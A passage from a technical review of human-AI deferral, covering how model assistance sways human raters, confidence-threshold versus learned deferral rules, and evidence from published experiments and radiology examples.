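Seeing the model's answer moves people's accuracy towards the model's. Deferring to people is worthwhile only where they are more accurate than the model, so in those cases seeing the answer lowers their accuracy and shrinks the advantage of deferral by the fraction p. If p is about one sixth, people's accuracy without the answer (h) is 58.4% and the model's accuracy (m) is 50%, the formula h − p(h − m) predicts that people who see the answer will be 57.0% accurate. This is close to the roughly 56.5% implied by the changes that Bondi and colleagues observed.

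Assistance helps on deferred items only if it sways people more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. The table shows human accuracy without and with several kinds of assistance. Some values are calculated from other published figures.

| Assistance | Items the model got right | Items the model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only (Bondi and colleagues) | 66% → 71% | 51% → 42% |
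| Evidence, reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 86% | 62% → about 45% |
| Evidence only (Jain and colleagues) | 71% → 79% | 62% → 64% |
| Three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 76% → 84% | 37% → 21% |
| Task split into smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | 78% → 89% | 36% → 22% |

The last two rows come from methods Shi and colleagues designed to avoid blind trust. In the first, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without its confidence. In the second, Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The committees' overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the three possible answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions. But shared errors increased greatly. With the three possible answers, the committees corrected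 Sonnet on about 7% of all items instead of 12.7%, and κ rose from about 0.39 to about 0.61.

People with assistance can copy the model's answers. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its three candidates was right, raters who chose one of the three picked the correct one 11% of the time on the deceptive messages and 16% on the preferred replies. People often had little to do on the smaller questions. On the questions of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of the sessions.

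For one of the trading agent's reports, deferring to human raters would have corrected Sonnet's error only if the raters had not seen Sonnet's candidates. The agent had bought shares after repeated inside tips, and its report to the manager mentioned the tips. The reference label is "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed with it. Three other raters saw Sonnet's candidates, including an argument that the agent was trying to hide the real reason for the trade. All three answered "deceptive", with less confidence than the unassisted raters. Sonnet alone also answered "deceptive", but its confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to defer the report.

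The benefits of assistance, by contrast, mostly disappeared when Shi and colleagues combined individual raters' answers with the models' by choosing whichever had the higher confidence. Assistance made people more accurate on items the model got right, but the combined system uses the model's answer on many of those anyway. On items the model got wrong, the combination with raters given the three candidates was 7.2 points less accurate than the one with unassisted raters. With raters given the smaller questions, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be chance.

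These comparisons are not randomised. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned raters to conditions at random. Only 11 people gave all the unassisted answers on the robot tasks, compared with 43 for the smaller questions, so a few careful or careless raters could have changed the results. The assistants also could not search the web, while the comparison models could on two of the datasets. This may be why the three candidates lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points on facts that require a web search. However, accuracy on the models' errors fell by a similar amount with two different methods, and Bondi and colleagues' randomised experiment also found a fall.

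### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the model's assistance and leave out the part that people copy. In their second round, groups of about 72 raters each saw a different selection of the model's output: its search results, the quotations it had chosen as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, and another saw no model output.

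Only the combination of search results and quotations clearly improved accuracy on the deferred sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. As the table shows, raters given this combination did better on sentences the model got right and no worse on those it got wrong. A quotation can help even when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because the rater can read it and reach a different one. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy where the model was right and lost the most where it was wrong. The two opposing arguments had little effect either way, perhaps because the text was so long that people ignored it.

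The researchers then collected more ratings from people who had the evidence, so that each sentence again had enough for a majority vote. This vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 deferred sentences, more than the first raters' 80.6% on the whole set. The combined system's accuracy was 91.3% with the new votes and 89.3% with the original unassisted votes, compared with 87.7% for the model alone.

The evidence probably doesn't account for all of the extra two points. The 89.3% came from the first round, while anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in the new one, so many of the raters had more practice. In the third round, practised raters brought the system to 90.3% without any help and 90.5% with the evidence, so by then the evidence made no clear difference. The second round better supports a benefit from the evidence, because the groups worked at the same time, but that benefit seems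 to depend on how skilled the raters are.

Showing practised raters the full output, with verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the deferred sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A possible explanation follows from the formula above. The model was right on 60.5% of these sentences. Unpractised raters were about seven points more accurate than the model, so being drawn towards its answers would lower their accuracy only slightly, and they gained something from its reasoning. Practised raters were nearly 14 points more accurate than the model, so the same pull would lower their accuracy about twice as much.

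By the same reasoning, experts who outperform the model by more on the deferred items would lose more accuracy from seeing its answers. But experts may also be better at recognising wrong answers, which would reduce the loss. None of these experiments tested this on a group of professionals.

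## Deferral rules trained on the human's errors

A confidence threshold uses information about the model but not about the person who receives the deferred inputs. In most of the experiments and records described so far, people did worse on those inputs than on others, which reduced the gain from deferring. Researchers have tried to recover some of that gain with rules like CoDoC, which learn from people's past answers and can let the model keep inputs that are also hard for people.

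### The assumption behind a fixed cost

In rejection learning, which Chow began, each refusal to answer carries a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.15 for a refusal, the policy with the lowest expected penalty is to answer only when the chance of error is below 15%, which is a confidence threshold of 85%.

This calculation is the same no matter who takes the refused cases. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's actual decision on each input, and called the approach learning to defer. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every input. If we ignore the cost of the radiologist's time, setting a fixed penalty of 0.15 therefore means assuming that the radiologist has a 15% chance of error on every scan, however unclear. A planner who uses the radiologist's average accuracy to predict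 the gain from deferring also assumes that the chance of error is the same on every scan.

### When a threshold is good enough

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out when this assumption does harm. They studied cascades, in which a small model passes some inputs to a larger and more expensive one, but the mathematics also applies to a person. Let m(x) be the probability that the first judge is right on input x, h(x) the probability that the second judge is right, and c the cost of asking the second judge. The best possible rule defers if

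h(x) − m(x) > c

If the second judge's accuracy h is the same for every input, its advantage is largest on the inputs with the lowest m, so a threshold on m selects exactly the right ones. The threshold works equally well even if h varies, as long as ranking the inputs by m gives the same order as ranking them by m − h.

A threshold can therefore be the best rule even when difficulty is fully shared. Suppose a radiologist's chance of reading a scan correctly is 0.5 + 0.4m, where m is the model's chance. The order of difficulty is then the same for both. But the radiologist's accuracy falls by only four points for every ten-point fall in the model's, so the radiologist's advantage is still greatest where m is lowest. A rule trained on the radiologist's errors could not improve on a threshold set in the right place.

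The threshold should be m = 0.83, where the model and the radiologist are equally accurate. If the model averages 90%, the radiologist averages 86%, and a planner who relied on that average would set the threshold at 0.86. The system would then defer some scans that the model reads better. In this example, shared difficulty makes the gain from deferral smaller than expected, and only the threshold needs correcting.

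A threshold selects the wrong inputs if the person's accuracy falls faster than the model's, or if it varies between inputs with the same model confidence. Jitkrittum and colleagues created these conditions in image classification, using a second model in place of the person. In one experiment, the second model was trained on all the pictures in 119 dog categories but as few as 2% of the other pictures. A threshold sent it any picture that the first model was unsure about, including many without dogs. A trained rule deferred mainly pictures of dogs and was more accurate for the same number of deferrals.

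In another experiment, Jitkrittum and colleagues came closer to testing inputs that are hard for everyone. They gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of 100 categories, so both models did badly on those categories. The threshold rule wasted deferrals on these pictures, while trained rules left them to the first model and deferred others instead. When the labels were clean and the second model was an ordinary, more accurate classifier, trained rules improved little or not at all on the threshold rule.

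### Estimating who is more likely to be right

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derive the corresponding rule for a person whose time costs nothing: defer if the person is at least as likely as the model to be right. Nobody knows either probability for a new input, so a developer has to estimate both.

The developer first trains the model in the usual way and calibrates its confidence to estimate its chance of being right. The developer then collects inputs that have both a reference label and a person's answer, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a second model to predict that mark from the input alone. For a new input, the system compares the first model's confidence with the second model's estimate of the person's chance of being right, and defers to the person if that estimate is higher. The person has to judge only the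 deferred inputs, because the second model doesn't need the person's answer. The system for retinal photographs described earlier used separate error estimates of this kind.

In the radiology example, the hospital deferred the 200 scans on which the model was least confident, and the model was right on 70% of them. Suppose half of these scans come from a type of scanner that was rare in the model's training data, and the other half show dense tissue. The model's confidence is 70% on all of them, but the radiologist is more accurate on one kind than the other.

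| | Model right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|
| 100 scans from the unfamiliar scanner | 70 | 90 |
| 100 scans of dense tissue | 70 | 60 |

A threshold on the model's confidence cannot separate the two kinds of scan, because the confidence is the same on both. The system must therefore keep all 200 scans, which gives 140 right answers, or defer them all, which gives 150. The trained rule defers the first kind, where the radiologist is right 90% of the time and the model 70%, and keeps the second, where the radiologist is right 60% of the time and the model 70%. This gives 160 right answers and halves the radiologist's work compared with deferring every scan.

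The planner who relied on the radiologist's average expected a gain of 30. The threshold achieves 10 and the trained rule achieves 20, so the trained rule recovers half of the threshold's shortfall.

This recovery depends on the radiologist's errors being predictable. If the radiologist had a 75% chance of being right on each of the 200 scans, the trained rule would defer them all and get the same 150 right answers as the threshold. Jitkrittum and colleagues point out that in cascades, when the second judge's errors are hard to predict, the best estimate of its chance of error is close to a constant, so the trained rule turns back into a threshold.

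### Training the model and the rule together

Mozannar and Sontag also propose training a single network both to predict labels and to decide when to defer. The network has one output for each label and an extra output for deferral. Training always rewards it for choosing the correct label, and also rewards it for deferring on inputs that the person got right. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score for each label becomes proportional to that label's probability, and the score for deferral becomes proportional to the person's chance of being right. Choosing the output with the highest score then applies the rule above.

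Joint training can help a small model by letting it leave the inputs that people handle well to them and specialise in the rest. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, take this further with a method that doesn't penalise the network for mislabelling an input that the person got right, as long as it defers. The model may then be very inaccurate on deferred inputs, which would make it a poor backup when no person is available. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always find a linear model and linear deferral rule that together do clearly better than guessing, even when some such pair would make no errors, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

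### Results with recorded human answers

Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on the crowd-labelled photographs of CIFAR-10H. They simulated an average annotator by drawing one of the recorded answers for each photograph. These answers were right 95.2% of the time. The jointly trained system reached 96.3% accuracy and deferred 48% of the photographs, compared with 95.1% and 21% for a system with separate estimates. Both systems use human errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether either is better than a threshold.

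These figures imply that people were right on about 93% of the photographs the first system deferred and 91% of those the second deferred. Both are below people's average of 95.2%, so even rules trained on people's errors sent people photographs that were harder than average for them. Such a rule is meant to defer inputs where people have the largest advantage over the model, and those inputs can still be fairly hard for people.

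Mozannar and colleagues later compared six trained methods with a confidence threshold. Nine of their tasks used recorded human answers. The table shows the combined system's accuracy with the threshold and with two of the trained methods.

| Task | Threshold | Separate estimates | Joint training (2023 method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 96.6% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
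| Hateful or offensive tweets | 92.6% | 92.1% | 92.4% |
| Noisy photographs, noise level 80 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.2% |
| Noisy photographs, noise level 95 | 87.5% | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Noisy photographs, noise level 110 | 80.9% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| Noisy photographs, noise level 125 | 75.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9% | 90.5% | 91.3% |
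| Average | 86.6% | 86.2% | 86.5% |

On four of the nine tasks, the threshold was more accurate than all six trained methods, and it was never more than 1.4 percentage points behind the best of them. Separate estimates beat the threshold on only three of the nine tasks, although Mozannar and colleagues describe them as better than a threshold and recommend trying them first. The 2020 joint method had earlier beaten separate estimates on CIFAR-10H by 1.2 points, but in this test it was 0.8 points behind them. The two tests used different networks and training data, so the ranking of the methods seems to depend on such details.

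Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Each test used a fifth of the 1,200 noisy photographs, so one percentage point is two or three photographs. Mozannar and colleagues averaged their results over five random splits of the data, but their table gives no margins of error.

The threshold in this comparison was also better informed than a planner's guess, because the researchers chose the value that gave the highest combined accuracy on a separate set of inputs with human answers. It reflected how well people did on low-confidence inputs overall, but not which ones they got wrong. For these tasks, choosing the threshold this way seems to have achieved nearly all of the available gain.

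Training on the human's errors may help more when the human is an expert. The best trained method beat the threshold by 0.6 and 1.4 points on the two X-ray tasks in the table, and separate estimates did better than model uncertainty alone on the retinal photographs. Doctors' errors may follow patterns that a model can learn, whereas a crowd worker's errors on small photographs are partly lapses of attention. The evidence is thin, since even the larger gap of 1.4 points is only about 11 scans per test. On two further X-ray tasks, no method was more accurate than the human alone, and the 2023 joint method deferred every scan.

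More recent results don't show a clear advantage for trained rules either, including Shi and colleagues' experiments, where routing rules did poorly. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) compared which inputs are deferred by a threshold, by separate estimates and by the 2023 joint method, on four datasets with human answers.

All three methods deferred many cases from classes that were rare in the training data. A collapsed lung appeared in 3.2% of the training X-rays. With a target of deferring 10% of all X-rays, the threshold deferred 48% of those with a collapsed lung, separate estimates deferred 46% and joint training deferred 38%. When the researchers made one class of tweet rare in training, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90% with every method. These similar shares are consistent with the small differences in accuracy in the 2023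 comparison, though the methods may have deferred different tweets.

### Simulated experts

Trained rules look much better when the human is simulated. In the three such tasks in Mozannar and colleagues' comparison, the best trained method beat the threshold by 5, 8 and 11 points. In one of these tasks, a simulated expert classified the CIFAR-10 photographs. The expert was always right on five of the ten categories. On the other five, it guessed at random among all ten, so it was right 10% of the time.

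For this expert, an image's difficulty depends only on its category. If cats are among the chosen five, a blurred, half-hidden cat is exactly as easy as a clear one. Blur affects real people, as it does models, and people's accuracy differs much less between categories. In CIFAR-10H, people were right on 91.0% of the cats and 97.8% of the horses. A trained rule has far more to exploit in this expert's 90-point gap between categories than in a gap of seven points.

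The other two simulated tasks used artificial data. In the simpler one, the human was perfect on exactly those inputs whose labels the model could predict no better than chance, which is the opposite of shared difficulty. The 11-point advantage comes from this task.

| Benchmark | Second judge | What determines the second judge's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Madras and colleagues: reoffending, patients' health | Simulated | A network's own errors; in one version, 30% of its answers are also reversed for one age group or sex |
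| Mozannar and Sontag: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Simulated | The category |
| Mozannar and Sontag: tweets | Simulated | The dialect of the tweet |
| Mozannar and Sontag: chest X-rays | Simulated | Whether the X-ray shows a support device |
| Mozannar and Sontag: CIFAR-10H | Recorded answers | Real human error |
| Jitkrittum and colleagues | A second model | That model's training |
| Mozannar and colleagues: three tasks | Simulated | The category or region of the data |
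| Mozannar and colleagues: all other tasks | Recorded answers | Real human error |
| Pesenti and colleagues: four datasets | Recorded answers | Real human error |

In Mozannar and Sontag's X-ray experiment, the result depended on how they simulated the expert. They set the expert's probability of being right separately for X-rays with and without a support device, such as a tube. When both probabilities were 70%, separate estimates did no better than a threshold, as the theory predicts for a judge with constant accuracy. When the probabilities differed, separate estimates did better. Because the researchers chose the probabilities, this advantage doesn't show how much a hospital would gain with its own radiologists.

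Madras and colleagues' simulated decision-makers are somewhat more realistic, because they are networks trained on real data and can do poorly on the same cases as the model. However, the one that predicted reoffending also received data on whether each defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which gave it the correct answer for those who had. In the version with reversed answers, trained systems learned to defer less often for the group on which the decision-maker was unreliable.

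Simulations can show that a method finds a pattern in human errors when there is one, but not that experts' errors have such a pattern or that it differs enough from the model's own to be useful. Some studies still used simulated experts in 2026, including those on expert drift and fatigue mentioned earlier.

### Learning where people fail

Even an oracle router fails on inputs that both the person and the model get wrong. A trained rule can at most recognise such inputs and save the person's time. To get them right, the system needs something new, such as a second scan or a specialist with different training.

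Training a deferral rule on human errors requires records of people's answers to hard inputs, especially their mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag derive a limit on how much worse a trained system can be than the best one available, and that limit depends partly on the number of human errors in the training data, not just the number of answers. Their CIFAR-10H experiment had human answers for 5,000 training photographs, but at an error rate of 4.8%, only about 240 were wrong.

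With so few errors to learn from, a rule can easily learn patterns that occur only in its training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues saw this in a version of the dog experiment in which the specialist was also trained on 8% of the other pictures, which made its errors less predictable. One trained rule, although only a small network, did well on its training data but failed on new pictures.

The radiology example also requires a lot of data. If the radiologist is right on 60 of the 100 dense scans, the 95% margin of error is about ten points, as large as the gap between the radiologist's 60% and the model's 70%. Finding those 100 scans took 1,000 examinations. The hospital would need far more to study missed cancers. At the Dutch detection rate of 6.7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, finding 100 cancers would take about 15,000 examinations, and the model will have low confidence on only some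 of them.

Madras and colleagues suggest combining answers from many decision-makers, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Combining answers would provide more data on the weaknesses that most radiologists share, but it would miss an individual's strengths, such as unusual skill at reading dense tissue.

People's accuracy can also change once the rule is in use. Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. The pictures were ones that the 2023 joint method had deferred. Some people saw equal numbers of both kinds, and others saw mostly one kind. Those who saw mostly one kind were less accurate on that kind, whichever it was. The researchers suspect that these participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers. Harder pictures probably don't explain this, because all groups saw pictures from the same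 screened collection. A rule trained on answers to an ordinary mix of inputs may therefore overestimate how well people will do on the mix it sends them.

Once in use, a deferral system also stops collecting some of the human answers it needs. If the rule gives dense scans to the model because radiologists used to read them badly, radiologists will stop reading them, and the hospital won't find out if its radiologists improve. The hospital could avoid this by sending radiologists a small random sample of these scans.
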